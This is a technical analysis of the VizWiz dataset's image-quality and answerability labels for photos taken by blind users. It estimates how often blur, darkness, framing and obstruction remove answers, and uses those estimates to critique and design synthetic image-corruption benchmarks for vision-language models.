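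Workers probably disagreed about framing because they had to judge whether parts of "necessary items" were missing, and what is necessary depends on what the user wanted to know. Workers who did not know the question had to guess. For example, a carton half outside the picture is well framed for a user who asked about the date, as long as the date is visible.

Of the six named flaws, obstruction and darkness have the highest rates of unrecognizable images, at just over 47% each. Blur has a much lower rate, but it is so common that about 4,100 images are both blurred and unrecognizable, compared with about 670 that are both obstructed and unrecognizable. Of all unrecognizable images, 71.2% are badly framed, 71.0% are blurred and 11.6% are obstructed.

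The labels record whether a flaw is present but not how severe it is, so they don't show that blur does about half as much damage as an obstruction. A worker may tick blur for slightly soft edges but not tick obstruction for a finger at the very corner of the picture. The 25.5% is an average over the mild and severe blur in blind photographers' pictures, so it can't be assigned to any particular severity in a corruption suite.

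The form probably strengthened the link between flaws and unrecognizable images. A worker who had just pressed a button about severe quality issues then had to tick at least one box, and would feel some pressure to name a flaw. A worker who had written a good caption would not feel that pressure.

Rotation is the exception, since rotated images are unrecognizable less often than the rest. Chiu and colleagues point out that viewers can tilt their heads or turn the picture on the screen. Another reason may be that people can tell a picture is sideways only if they can make out what is in it, which is impossible with a completely black photograph. The rotation label is also less trustworthy than some others. *It's trained by non-disabled people* reports that two votes were adequate for blur and framing but that rotation had to be recoded by hand.

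The 3.9% for "no flaws" looks like a contradiction, and Chiu and colleagues take it as a sign that judging image quality is subjective. The figure is small only because "no flaws" is such a common label. Of the unrecognizable images, 12.7% also have that label. Some of these may be sharp close-ups of a surface that nobody could identify, so a worker could fairly report no flaws and still find that the button for unrecognizable images gave the most accurate caption available. Others must come from disagreement between workers.

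### Flaws that occur together

Many photographs have several flaws. The obvious way to measure how closely two flaws go together is to count the images that have both, but the count depends heavily on how common each flaw is. More dark images are badly framed than obstructed, simply because bad framing is about fifteen times as common as obstruction. Chiu and colleagues therefore define what they call the interrelation index:

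$$I(A,B) = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B \mid \bar{A})}{P(B)}$$

Here $P(B \mid A)$ is the share of images with flaw $A$ that also have flaw $B$, and $P(B \mid \bar{A})$ is the share among images without flaw $A$. The index is 0 if the two flaws are unrelated, positive if they tend to occur together and negative if they tend not to. Chiu and colleagues print the values multiplied by 100.

| Flaw $A$ | Flaw $B$ | $I(A,B)$ | $I(B,A)$ | Images with both, relative to chance |
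|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | Obstruction | 1.49 | 1.47 | 2.4 times |
| Too dark | Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.93 | 1.9 times |
| Too dark | Too bright | 0.74 | 0.73 | 1.7 times |
| Blur | Too bright | 0.91 | 0.57 | 1.5 times |
| Blur | Obstruction | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.5 times |
| Framing | Blur | 0.37 | 0.28 | 1.2 times |
| Blur | Rotation | 0 | 0 | 1.0 times |
| Framing | Too dark | −0.21 | −0.10 | 0.9 times |

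The last column comes from rearranging the definition:

$$\frac{P(A,B)}{P(A)\,P(B)} = 1 + \big(1 - P(A)\big)\, I(A,B)$$

This formula recovers the number of images with any pair of labels. For "no flaws" and framing, the index is −0.71, so the share of images with both labels is $0.484 \times 0.556 \times (1 - 0.516 \times 0.71)$, or about 17%, which is well above the minimum of 4%. More than a third of the images labelled "no flaws" are also labelled as badly framed, and about a sixth are also labelled as blurred. The "no flaws" label alone is therefore not enough to select clean VizWiz photographs to corrupt.

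By the same calculation, 27% of images are both blurred and badly framed, so about 70% have at least one of these two flaws. The claim that half of the images have flaws is true only if "flawed" means having fewer than two votes for "none".

Chiu and colleagues describe the index as a measure of "causality from A to B" and write that if it is positive, the existence of $A$ must trigger $B$ to happen more. The index can't show this, because the left side of the rearranged formula stays the same when $A$ and $B$ are swapped, so it contains no information about direction. $I(\text{blur}, \text{bright})$ is 0.91 and $I(\text{bright}, \text{blur})$ is only 0.57 entirely because blur is more common than excess brightness. Their supplement proves that $I(A,B)$ is positive exactly when $I(B,A)$ is, so under their interpretation, the flaws in any pair with a positive index would cause each other.

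Philosophers who tried to define causes as events that raise the probability of their effects ran into the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) notes that raising probability is symmetric, and that two events can each make the other more likely because a third event causes both. In its example, the mercury in a barometer drops before a storm but doesn't cause it, since low air pressure causes both.

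In VizWiz, 0.53% of the images, or about 200, are both too dark and too bright, while chance alone would give about 0.3%. Chiu and colleagues were surprised by this overlap and looked at the pictures. Blind users had often taken them in poorly lit places, unaware that the phone had switched on its light automatically, which left a bright spot in dark surroundings. The poor lighting therefore caused both flaws. Darkening a clean photograph on a computer would not add the bright spot, and removing the spot from a real photograph would leave the rest of the room dark.

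Some of the association may come from the workers rather than the photographs. Some people tick boxes more readily than others. With only five workers per image, two workers who tick readily can make an image much more likely to have several flaws accepted, even if the flaws have no physical connection.

Flaws that occur together also make the rates of unrecognizable images harder to interpret. By the same formula, about 62% of obstructed images and 63% of overly bright images are also blurred, compared with 41% of all images. The 47.5% rate for obstruction therefore describes obstructed photographs as blind people take them, most of which are also blurred. A finger over part of an otherwise sharp picture is probably less harmful. To get closer to the effect of obstruction alone, a builder can use the individual votes to compare images that have no accepted flaw with images whose only accepted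 flaw is obstruction.

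## Estimating how often poor image quality removes the answer

Chiu and colleagues matched their quality labels to the answerability labels of the same photographs, so we can check how often people could answer a question about a blurred, dark or obstructed picture. The first and last columns of figures below are theirs, and the middle one is calculated from them.

| Label | Unanswerable, among questions on images with the label | Unanswerable, among questions on images without it | Share of all unanswerable questions whose image has the label |
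|---|---|---|---|
| No flaws | 16.4% | 40.2% | 27.7% |
| Rotation | 29.3% | 28.6% | 17.9% |
| Framing | 34.1% | 21.9% | 66.2% |
| Blur | 40.7% | 20.4% | 58.2% |
| Too dark | 50.0% | 27.4% | 9.8% |
| Too bright | 52.1% | 27.4% | 9.7% |
| Obstruction | 54.2% | 27.7% | 6.8% |
| Unrecognizable | 58.7% | 23.5% | 30.2% |
| All images | 28.7% | | |

Rotation makes almost no difference to how often questions are unanswerable, while every other named flaw is associated with a clearly higher rate. Chiu and colleagues reasonably conclude that unrecognizable images are a major reason for unanswerable questions, but about 70% of the unanswerable questions came with images that counted as recognizable. People were also unable to answer one in six questions about images labeled "no flaws".

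### Three estimates

Nobody can measure how many VizWiz questions people could have answered from a better photograph of the same view, because those photographs don't exist. The published rates allow three estimates, each based on a different assumption.

The narrowest one counts a question only if it is unanswerable and its image is unrecognizable:

$$0.148 \times 0.587 = 0.087$$

Chiu and colleagues report the same 8.7%. They trained one of their models to sort questions into three mutually exclusive classes (answerable, unrecognizable image, content missing), so an answerable question could no longer count as having an unrecognizable image. This lowered the share of questions with unrecognizable images from 14.8% to 8.7%.

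The 8.7% estimate assumes that poor quality removes an answer only when the picture is too poor to describe, and that whenever the answer is missing from such a picture, poor quality is the cause. The first assumption is false for pictures like the milk carton with the unreadable date. The second is doubtful, because a date on the back of the carton would be missing from a sharp photograph as well. If 16.4% of the questions on unrecognizable images had no answer in view anyway, the estimate falls to $0.148 \times (0.587 - 0.164)$, or 6.3%. So 8.7% is a low estimate but not a strict minimum.

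Another approach is to take the rate for images with "no flaws" as the normal rate and subtract it from the rate for all images:

$$0.287 - 0.164 = 0.123$$

Epidemiologists use the same subtraction to estimate how much of a disease a risk factor accounts for. Here, it assumes that 16.4% of the questions about flawed pictures would have been unanswerable even if the pictures had been good.

The broadest estimate blames quality for every unanswerable question whose image lacks the "no flaws" label:

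$$0.287 - 0.484 \times 0.164 = 0.208$$

This estimate is surely too high. A slightly blurry photograph of the wrong side of a carton counts in full, even though sharpening it would not reveal the answer.

| Estimate | Share of all questions | Share of unanswerable questions | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable and unrecognizable | 8.7% | 30% | reported by Chiu and colleagues |
| Excess over the "no flaws" rate | 12.3% | 43% | calculated from their figures |
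| Unanswerable without the "no flaws" label | 20.8% | 72% | calculated from their figures |

These shares are roughly 2,900, 4,000 and 6,800 of the 32,842 questions in the current release. The 12.3% seems the most useful single figure, because it includes legible pictures with an illegible detail and still allows for questions whose answer was never in view.

The estimate depends heavily on the 16.4% normal rate, and the "no flaws" images are an imperfect comparison group because many of them also have the framing or blur label. Some of their questions probably lost their answers to poor quality too. For each percentage point that the true normal rate is below 16.4%, the estimate rises by one point. With a normal rate of 13%, for example, it would be 15.7%.

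### What the rates mean for a corruption suite

In VizWiz, people could answer 59% of the questions on blurred images and 41% of those on unrecognizable ones. Someone building a test from corrupted images who discarded every visibly blurred picture would therefore lose more answerable questions than unanswerable ones. Discarding only the unrecognizable pictures would not be enough, because 23.5% of the remaining VizWiz questions would still be unanswerable.

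The rates need an adjustment before anyone compares them with a corruption suite. The suite starts from questions that people can answer from the clean image, while some VizWiz questions had no answer in view at any quality. Let $b$ be the share of those questions, and let $r$ be the share of the others whose answer a flaw removes. If the two are independent,

$$P(\text{answerable} \mid \text{flaw}) = (1-b)(1-r)$$

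With $b = 0.164$, the value for blur is $r = 1 - 0.593/0.836 = 0.29$. The values are 0.40 for darkness, 0.43 for excess brightness, 0.45 for obstruction and 0.51 for unrecognizable images. Blur in blind photographers' images is therefore associated with the loss of about three in ten answers. Like the earlier rates for blur, this figure covers all severities. It also has the weaknesses of the 16.4% used to calculate it, so it can't replace a check of the corrupted images.

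### Why people can answer from bad pictures

Many questions can be answered with very little information from the picture. In *Visual Challenges in the Everyday Lives of Blind People*, Brady, Morris and colleagues (2013) analyzed a random sample of 1,000 questions from the first year of the VizWiz application. They point out that even a small, blurry patch of an object is enough to tell its color. They also note that people fill in what they can't see. For example, a pink bottle showing only the letters "Pept" is most likely Pepto-Bismol, a stomach medicine.

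Brady and colleagues also scored the photographs. A researcher started each one at 5 points and took off a point each for blur, bad lighting, bad framing, and an object or finger in the way. Only 18% kept all 5 points. The researcher was unsure of the main subject in 5% of photographs with one or two flaws and in 23% of those with three. The researcher judged the photographs without hearing the questions, so these percentages reflect whether the main subject was recognizable, not whether the detail the user wanted was visible.

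An image can also be labeled "unrecognizable" even when most workers could caption it. About 40% of the images with this label got it from only two of the five workers, while the other three wrote a caption. People could very likely answer some of the questions about these images.

The workers who judged recognizability also did not see the question, which can hint at what the image shows. An annotator who reads "What color is this shirt?" can infer that the colored blur is a shirt. The two groups were recruited separately, and some people give up sooner than others.

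Finally, VizWiz counts a question as answerable if enough people tried to answer it, and some of them were guessing. The television that got eight different sizes from eight annotators is answerable, for example. The 59% and 41% therefore probably overstate how often people could read the answer correctly, and a builder who needs a correct answer should also require agreement among the replies.

### How much depends on the question

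If color survives blur better than small print does, the same corruption removes more answers from a benchmark full of labels and receipts than from one about the color of shirts. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Vision Skills Needed to Answer Visual Questions*, classified VizWiz questions by the skills people need to answer them. They showed five workers each image with its question and ten answers, and counted a skill as needed if at least three workers chose it.

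| Skill | VizWiz (22,204 questions) | VQA 2.0 (5,034 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing objects | 93% | 98% |
| Reading text | 45% | 6% |
| Recognizing colors | 22% | 17% |
| Counting | 1.5% | 17% |

These shares can't show directly that text questions become unanswerable more often, because Zeng and colleagues left out the unanswerable questions. They had to, since nobody can know which skills a missing answer would have required. The sample that Brady and colleagues studied includes unanswerable questions, but comparing the two samples doesn't solve the problem, because Brady and colleagues put each question into one category according to what the user wanted, while Zeng and colleagues counted every skill needed to answer it. For example, "What is this?" is an identification question in the first scheme and often a reading question in the second.

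A loss rate from VizWiz might be far off for a dataset with a different share of questions that require reading. Suppose, using invented rates, that a blur removes the answer to 60% of the questions that require reading and 10% of the rest. With the VizWiz mix, it removes $0.45 \times 0.6 + 0.55 \times 0.1$, or about 33% of the answers. With the VQA 2.0 mix, the same blur removes $0.06 \times 0.6 + 0.94 \times 0.1$, or 13%.

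Disagreement among annotators is not a reliable measure of how often poor image quality removes the answer. Zeng and colleagues found that annotators' replies vary most for questions that require reading, in both datasets. In VizWiz, the replies to these questions usually differed because of level of detail (81% of the questions) and ambiguity (71%), as one would expect when people summarize a long label in a few words.

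Better evidence comes from *It's trained by non-disabled people*, although its researchers were only preparing test images. They selected VizWiz photographs of products that at least three of five crowdworkers could caption. In 729 of these, almost no worker had marked any flaw. In another 1,696, at least four workers had agreed on one or more flaws. The researchers then tried to identify the product, brand and variety in each photograph, searching online for the packaging where necessary, and dropped the photographs where they could not. They kept all 729 good photographs but only 1,130 of the 1,696 flawed ones.

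So a third of the flawed pictures were good enough for a caption but not for a verified answer to "Which product is this, exactly?" This comparison is more convincing than the rates for all of VizWiz because every picture had the same question. It is still imperfect because the researchers excluded some images for showing only a barcode, which depends on where the user pointed the camera, and had already removed good photographs with slight distortions.

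Gurari and colleagues also found evidence that the question matters. They trained models to predict which VizWiz questions are unanswerable and measured average precision, on which random guessing would score about 29. A model given only the image scored 64, and one given both the image and the question scored 71.7. Most of the useful information was in the image, but the question clearly added some.

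### Medicine packages and a recent diary study

The losses look larger for important text. Davis, Xie and Gurari (2019), in *Challenges for Blind and Vision Impaired Users of a Visual Question Answering Tool*, examined 265 pictures of medication packages from VizWiz users. Two coders, who agreed on 85% to 95% of their judgments, found that 46% of the pictures were legible, 40% contained clear indicators of the information the user was looking for, and only 6% contained complete information.

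The study doesn't show that poor quality removed 54% of the answers, although later papers invite that conclusion by tending to quote the 46% legibility rate by itself. A package can be illegible in places and still show a brand name in large letters, which answers "What medicine is this?" A legible front also doesn't give the dose if the dose is printed on the side. The 6% suggests that missing information of this kind was very common, since a single photograph rarely covers everything on a package, however sharp it is. Still, a legibility rate below one half is a good reason to expect questions about small print to do worse than the VizWiz average.

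A newer study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), found a much lower rate of unanswerable questions. Twenty blind and low-vision people used a test application for two weeks in late 2024. They took a photograph, received a one-sentence description from GPT-4o, a vision-language model, and could then ask questions. The researchers judged 77 of the 626 questions (12.3%) unanswerable because the photograph lacked enough visual evidence. Some photographs, for instance, were very blurry, taken too close, or missing the necessary context.

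This 12.3% matches the 12.3% excess calculated above only by coincidence. It includes content that was never in view, so the comparable figure is the 28.7% for all of VizWiz. Better phone cameras may explain part of the drop, but the procedure probably explains more. Participants heard a description first and could skip the question if the picture had obviously failed, as they did in about a third of their entries. Seven of the 20 participants had low vision, and some may have been able to see roughly where they were pointing the phone. A builder therefore can't assume that 28.7%, or any share derived from it, holds for other photos taken by blind people.

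### Flaws in company, and content that was never in view

The rates by flaw overlap. The shares of unanswerable questions with each of the six named flaws add up to 169%, which means many questions are counted two or three times. The rarer flaws might therefore look harmful only because they occur alongside blur.

More frequent blur can't be the whole explanation. Suppose obstructed images differed from others only in being blurred more often, in 62% of cases. Their unanswerable rate would then be $0.62 \times 0.407 + 0.38 \times 0.204$, or 33%, but the actual rate is 54.2%. The same calculation for overly bright images also gives 33%, against an actual 52.1%. Either these flaws make some questions unanswerable on their own, or the blur that accompanies them is unusually severe. The labels can't distinguish between these possibilities because they don't record severity.

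Missing content is a more serious problem for all three estimates. If people who take blurred photographs also tend to miss the thing they are asking about, some of the failures attributed to blur are due to bad aim. The study by Bhattacharya and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. As described earlier, its annotators marked "answer not present" far more often for low-quality images. Poor images also tended to come with improper questions, such as recordings that had been cut short. The link was weak (0.17 on the study's scale from 0 to 1), but a bad photograph can't damage a sound recording, so the two probably share a cause.

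The figures from Brady and colleagues lend little support to inexperience with the application as the common cause. People's first photographs scored 3.65 points on average, slightly more than the 3.41 for the general sample, and the 25 most active users improved only from 3.32 to 3.62 over time. The task itself may be a likelier cause. Someone who wants to read the small print on a carton has to hold the phone close, which makes it easier both to take the photo out of focus and to leave the print outside the frame.

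Bad framing should be treated separately because it removes an answer by leaving it outside the picture. Two thirds of the unanswerable questions have images with this label. These images are suitable for studying the effect of cropping, but they introduce error into estimates for blur or noise, which leave everything in the frame. The single-flaw comparison suggested earlier for obstruction would give a fairer estimate for blur, especially if made separately for questions about text, color and objects. The public training and validation labels are enough for this, except that someone would have to infer which skills the unanswerable questions require from their wording.

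### What the filter took out

Before publishing VizWiz, Gurari and colleagues removed 14,796 of the 48,169 candidate questions. Of these, 7,477 had fewer than two words in the question, and the other 7,319 were removed in a review for private or indecent material, though people sometimes describe all the removals as privacy filtering. In that review, crowdworkers flagged 4,626, mostly for visible faces, names, addresses or card numbers, and two in-house experts flagged 2,693 more, including the 578 suspicious low-quality images.

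The 578 pictures could make the estimates too low, because they are the kind of picture that removes answers, but their effect is limited. Even if all of them belonged with the unanswerable and unrecognizable questions, adding them to the 31,173 questions of the first release would raise the narrowest estimate from 8.7% to 10.4%.

The other 6,741 privacy removals may have the opposite effect. A reviewer who finds a name on a letter must be able to read it, so many of these pictures were presumably legible. If poor quality had removed none of their answers, adding all 7,319 removals back would give 8.5%, almost the published figure. That assumption is too optimistic, because a face can be visible even when the letter next to it is unreadable.

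The removed questions also differed in kind. In *VizWiz-Priv*, Gurari, Li and colleagues (2019) reviewed 13,626 images that the public set leaves out, either for privacy or because they had no question. They outlined 8,862 private regions, of which 58% were text. Of the 1,403 private images with a question, 62% had a question about the private content, such as the number on a new credit card. Private text covered about 6% of the image on average, compared with 11% for private objects such as faces. VizWiz is therefore short of questions about letters, prescriptions and bank cards, where the answer is small and slight blur does the most harm. Outsiders can't fill this gap from the released images, because the private regions were replaced with computer-generated content.

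### Unreadable to people, but still in the file

The 578 low-quality images were removed because someone might enhance them and find private details. The reviewers did not assume that information was gone just because people couldn't see it, and a benchmark builder shouldn't either.

Darkening is the simplest case. Digital images usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suppose the ink on a label has the value 20 and the paper 220. If a corruption divides every value by 50 and rounds, the ink becomes 0 and the paper 4. The label now looks black to most people, but anyone who brightens the image can read it again. If a corruption instead adds 240 to every value, the ink and paper both become 255, the maximum, and no software can tell them apart.

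Blur lies in between. Gaussian blur, the standard kind, averages each pixel with its neighbors, giving less weight to those further away. For a pattern of smooth stripes that repeats every $p$ pixels, a blur of width $\sigma$ pixels multiplies the contrast by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$$

A Gaussian blur with $\sigma = 4$ pixels reduces a difference of 200 brightness levels between stripes to 1.4 levels if the stripes repeat every 8 pixels. Hardly anyone would notice this difference on a screen, but it survives rounding, and software can amplify it. If the stripes repeat every 6 pixels, only 0.03 levels remain, and rounding almost always erases them. The strokes of small letters behave roughly like such stripes, so a slight difference in print size can determine whether a blurred date is recoverable. Noise or heavy compression after the blur would destroy even the 8-pixel stripes.

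The function $h$, and therefore the definition of a removed answer, is based on what people can do. That is the right standard for a clean comparison between people and models, but it has two consequences. First, a model that gives the correct date from a picture nobody could read may be detecting differences too faint for people to see, rather than guessing. Second, the result for people depends on their tools. The viewing tools that Chiu and colleagues list for their workers don't include a way to brighten the picture, so some of the dark photographs in VizWiz may be more readable than their labels suggest. Anyone who asks people to judge corrupted images has to decide whether to provide a brightness control, and should report the choice because it could change a large share of the labels for darkened images.

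## Choosing synthetic corruptions that resemble real flaws

The VizWiz flaw labels describe problems in photos taken by blind people, and current corruption suites cover these problems unevenly. Of four recent suites, all include blur and three include noise and weather effects. Only one crops the edges of the picture, although bad framing is the most common flaw in VizWiz.

### What the suites apply

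The four suites are VLM-RobustBench (Saxena and colleagues), Bench-C (Sui and colleagues), BRUCE (Rehman and Shafique), and the corruptions that Sun and colleagues used alongside Distract-Bench, their collection of pictures with distracting details.

| Suite | Released | Corruptions | Strengths | Source questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench-C | November 2025 | 19: brightness and similar changes, blur, noise, weather, digital artifacts | five | 849, from six multiple-choice benchmarks |
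| VLM-RobustBench | March 2026 | 49, including blur, noise, weather, patches, rotation, resampling and color changes | three for 42 of them; 7 are on or off | 1,401, from MMBench and the harder MMMU-Pro |
| Distract-Bench's corruption set | June 2026 | 20: noise, blur, weather, appearance changes, a blank image | five for most | 14,956, from eight benchmarks |
| BRUCE | August 2026 | Gaussian blur, low contrast, rotation, center crop, crops from each side | four for all but the side crops | multiple-choice chemistry and mathematics, from three datasets |

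None of the four papers reports checking whether people could still answer the questions from the corrupted images, which affects how far their main results can be trusted.

Sun and colleagues compared models trained to reason at length with the base models they came from. When both models in a pair answered a question correctly from the clean image, they either both succeeded or both failed on the corrupted image 91.1% of the time, on average. They conclude that models largely inherit their robustness to corruption from the base model. That may be right, but any two models would also fail together on questions whose answers the corruption had removed.

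The losses were largest on benchmarks that require reading. Besides the drop on charts mentioned earlier, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 19.3 percentage points on questions about text in photographs and 13.5 on infographics, but only 0.7 on one set of mathematics problems. Small print may have become illegible, or the model may be bad at reading degraded print that people can still make out.

Saxena and colleagues conclude that models tolerate changes in tone and compression but are fragile when a picture's spatial structure changes. On MMBench, the strongest JPEG compression lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by an average of 0.3 points, while the strongest "upsample" setting lowered them by 28.7. Across all nine models in the main comparison, the upsampling removed about two thirds of the benefit of having a picture.

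If the pictures were only enlarged, this loss should be entirely due to the models, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. But the paper's parameter list gives only the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6), not the final image size, so the pictures may also have been cropped. If the program cropped them to their original dimensions, a factor of 6 would leave one thirty-sixth of the scene. Looking at a few of the pictures would show whether it did.

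All 13 models that Sui and colleagues tested lost accuracy, by 4.0 to 11.5 points on average. They also measured how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, using the gap between its confidence in its top option and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wider gap after corruption lowers the score.

Suppose a model answers correctly with 90% confidence on a clean image, so the gap between its confidence and its correctness is 0.1. A corruption then removes the answer from the image, and the model's confidence spreads almost evenly over four options. The gap becomes about 0.25 if the top option is wrong and 0.75 if it is right. The score falls in both cases, even though low confidence is appropriate when the image no longer shows the answer.

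Side crops did far more damage than the other corruptions in BRUCE. On chemistry questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science problems, InternVL2.5-8B scored 85% on clean pictures and averaged 84% under blur, low contrast, rotation and center crops, but scored only 43% under side crops. Rehman and Shafique sorted the side-crop failures of all models by type, and their counts total about 26,100. According to the paper, the crop wholly or partly hid the answer labels or similar markers in 3,400 of these failures and removed relevant parts of the picture in another 1,100. At least 17% of the failures therefore involved missing evidence.

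The true share is probably higher. In the paper's worked example, the model has to compare the acidity of four molecules, and the crop removes parts of their structures. The paper classifies the resulting wrong answer as a misinterpretation of molecules and bonds.

### Matching each flaw to an operation

| VizWiz flaw | Nearest synthetic operation | Who applies it | Main difference from the real flaw |
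|---|---|---|---|
| Bad framing | off-center crop | Rehman and Shafique | the cut ignores what the photographer was aiming at |
| Blur | defocus, motion or Gaussian blur | all four (BRUCE only Gaussian) | usually the same blur across the whole picture |
| Wrong rotation | rotation | Saxena and colleagues (up to 30°), Rehman and Shafique (up to 20°) | a phone held sideways or upside down turns the picture by 90° or 180° |
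| Too dark | lower brightness | Saxena and colleagues | no extra noise or camera shake |
| Too bright | higher brightness | Saxena and colleagues | no local glare |
| Obstruction | opaque patch | Saxena and colleagues | sharp edges, and often in the center |
| no label | noise, weather, compression | all but Rehman and Shafique | no VizWiz rate to compare with |
| no label (the answer is on the far side of the object) | none | nobody | no operation on a picture can turn the object around |

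Sui and colleagues and Sun and colleagues also include a brightness corruption, but their descriptions don't give its direction.

VizWiz photographs can be noisy or heavily compressed, but the workers who labeled image quality had no option for marking either flaw, so the labels provide no rate to compare with synthetic noise or compression. Whether to include corruptions without a matching VizWiz label depends on the intended use. Snow, for example, matters for a driving benchmark but hardly for a question about a milk carton. It's best to report these corruptions separately from those that have a matching label.

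The usual blur operations blur the whole picture equally, but in a real photograph defocus depends on distance. If someone holds a carton too close to the phone, the label is out of focus while the kitchen behind it may be sharp. Uniform blur would make that background too blurry and might leave the label, which the question is about, too sharp. Someone building a test set who has the object's outline can blur the object more than its surroundings.

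Blur from camera shake also varies across the picture when the phone twists during the exposure. Synthetic motion blur usually smears the whole image along one straight line, so its direction matters a great deal for text. A horizontal smear merges the upright strokes of "ill" but preserves the horizontal bars of an "E", and a vertical smear does the reverse. With several directions at each strength, which dates people can read doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice.

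A phone in a dark room compensates with a longer exposure, which adds blur from camera shake, or by amplifying the signal, which adds noise. The strongest darkening in VLM-RobustBench multiplies the brightness of a clean photograph by 0.1, which adds neither blur nor noise. The result is darker than many real photographs but easier to restore. Adding some noise after darkening is therefore realistic, even though VizWiz has no label for noise.

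A finger over the lens is out of focus and usually comes in from the edge, whereas Saxena and colleagues place one of their patches in the exact center and another in a regular grid. Their vertical flip does not reproduce an upside-down photograph, because it also mirrors the letters.

Rotation can also remove part of the picture. If a program rotates a square picture by 30° and keeps the frame the same size, about 15% of the picture is cut off. To test rotation alone, the builder has to enlarge the frame or use quarter turns.

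### Aiming a crop or patch at the answer

A crop can remove the answer or leave it untouched, depending on where it falls. The answer-grounding dataset by Chen and colleagues helps distinguish these cases because it marks the part of the photograph that supports the answer to each of 9,998 VizWiz questions. For each question, two annotators saw the question with its most common answer and outlined the region by clicking points around it. The researchers kept the larger outline because the smaller one was typically part of it.

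The centers of the regions lie close to the middle of the photograph. Their average position is (0.48, 0.51) as fractions of its width and height, with standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.15. Chen and colleagues found this surprising, since blind photographers can't check that they have centered anything. The centers lie near the middle partly because a region that fills most of the picture must have its center there, and partly because the dataset includes only answerable questions.

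If the horizontal positions of the answer regions' centers follow a normal distribution, cropping out the left 20% of the picture removes the center for about 2% of the questions. This rises to 28% for a 40% crop, 80% for a 60% crop and 99% for an 80% crop. Increasing the crop from 20% to 60% can thus turn an almost harmless corruption into one that removes most answers. A patch in the middle also hides more answers than a patch of the same size elsewhere, and a center crop keeps most answers in the picture.

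To aim the operation, let $R$ be the answer region and $K$ the part of the picture that stays visible. The visible share of the region is

$$v = \frac{|R \cap K|}{|R|}$$

where the bars stand for area. The builder can make two versions of each picture with patches of the same size and shape, one covering the region ($v = 0$) and one away from it ($v = 1$). For the date on a milk carton, one patch would cover the date stamp and the other an equal area of the kitchen counter. Both versions lose the same amount of picture, but only one should lose the answer. If a model gets the date wrong when the patch is on the counter, that is very likely a model failure.

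This works best for small regions, because a region that fills most of the picture leaves no room for an equal patch elsewhere. Of the 2,373 regions in the test set, 1,456 (61%) cover at most a third of the photograph. Regions for questions about text, the questions most at risk, tend to be small and close to rectangular, which is convenient.

The visible share $v$ does not replace a human judgment of whether a question is still answerable. Annotators were told to outline everything that would lead to the answer. For a question about a shirt's color, that means the whole shirt, even though seeing a tenth of it may be enough. For a question about an expiration date, hiding a single digit can make the answer impossible to determine.

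Regions from flawed photographs are also unrepresentative. On average, a region covers 28% of a picture with no quality issues, 47% of one with some and 83% of one with severe issues. Chen and colleagues found that 82% of the severely flawed pictures came with questions about color, which tend to have large regions. A builder should therefore start from the good photographs, which make up 1,930 of the 2,373 in the test set.

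Text-recognition software can't easily replace the outlines. It found text in 5,207 of the 9,998 regions, but the text contained the stored answer in only 372 of them.

Crops aimed at the answer region are good for testing models, but they can't be used to estimate how often bad framing removes an answer, because the dataset builder has decided that in advance. To estimate it, the crops should fall where a photographer's mistakes would put them. The closest available approximation is to offset the crops at random, ignoring the answer region.

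### Several flaws at once

All four suites apply one corruption at a time. Sui and colleagues chose this because mixed corruptions make it harder to tell which one changed the model's answer, but they list the absence of mixtures as a limitation. In VizWiz, flaws often occur together, and more than a quarter of the photographs are both blurred and badly framed.

Two corruptions can together remove an answer that neither removes alone. Suppose a crop cuts off the brand name on a carton and a blur makes the small print illegible. People can identify the product from either clue, so they fail only when both are gone. To detect such cases, the builder needs four versions of the picture: clean, cropped, blurred, and both cropped and blurred.

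Testing every combination takes many runs. Five operations (blur, brightness change, patch, crop and rotation) at three strengths each give 90 pairs. A method that needs fewer runs is to draw a VizWiz photograph at random, look up its flaw labels, and apply the matching operations to a clean picture. Repeating this reproduces how often the flaws occur together in VizWiz. The strengths have to come from elsewhere, since the labels don't record them.

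The order of operations matters too. The label in the earlier darkening example has ink at 20 and paper at 220, with a maximum possible value of 255. A blur reduces the difference between ink and paper to a tenth, and a brightening adds 150 to every value.

| Order | After the first step | After the second step | Difference left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten, then blur | 170 and 255 | about 208 and 217 | 8.5 |
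| Blur, then brighten | 110 and 130 | 255 and 255 | 0 |

Blurring an image before overexposing it is more realistic, because the lens and the moving hand blur the light before it reaches the sensor, where it can exceed the maximum the sensor can record. For the same reason, cropping and obstruction should come before motion blur and noise, and compression should come last.

### Choosing the strength

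Most suites define severity by a parameter of the operation, such as the width of a blur in pixels. This takes little computation, and anyone can repeat it if the code is public. But the same width can have very different effects, because the loss of contrast depends on the ratio of the blur's width to the spacing of the detail, as in the formula given earlier for stripes. A blur of 2 pixels erases tiny print and barely affects a headline in the same picture, so test designers should choose the width relative to the height of the letters or the size of the answer region.

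Models also resize images. Rehman and Shafique ran InternVL2.5-8B on images resized to 448 by 448 pixels. Shrinking a 1,344-pixel-wide diagram to that size reduces a 3-pixel blur to 1 pixel. It also discards fine detail from the clean version, so the blur has less to remove. This may partly explain the model's small losses under blur.

Even the stated width of a blur can be misleading. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, tested two models with one Gaussian blur, chosen to be "non-trivial but not catastrophic". Its stated width was 2 pixels, but the 5-by-5-pixel window cut off the outer part of the blur, reducing its actual width to about 1.3 pixels. Of the 100 questions that both models had answered correctly without the blur, each model got 3 wrong with it. The description fits that result, but nobody tested whether it also holds for people.

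The alternative is to define severity by how many questions people can still answer. For example, level 1 could be the strength at which people can still answer 90% of the questions, and level 3 the strength at which they can answer half. Then a level-3 blur and a level-3 darkening would be comparable, which they aren't in current suites. This requires many human judgments, and the levels apply only to datasets with a similar mix of questions. It makes sense to publish the pixel parameters too, so others can recreate the images.

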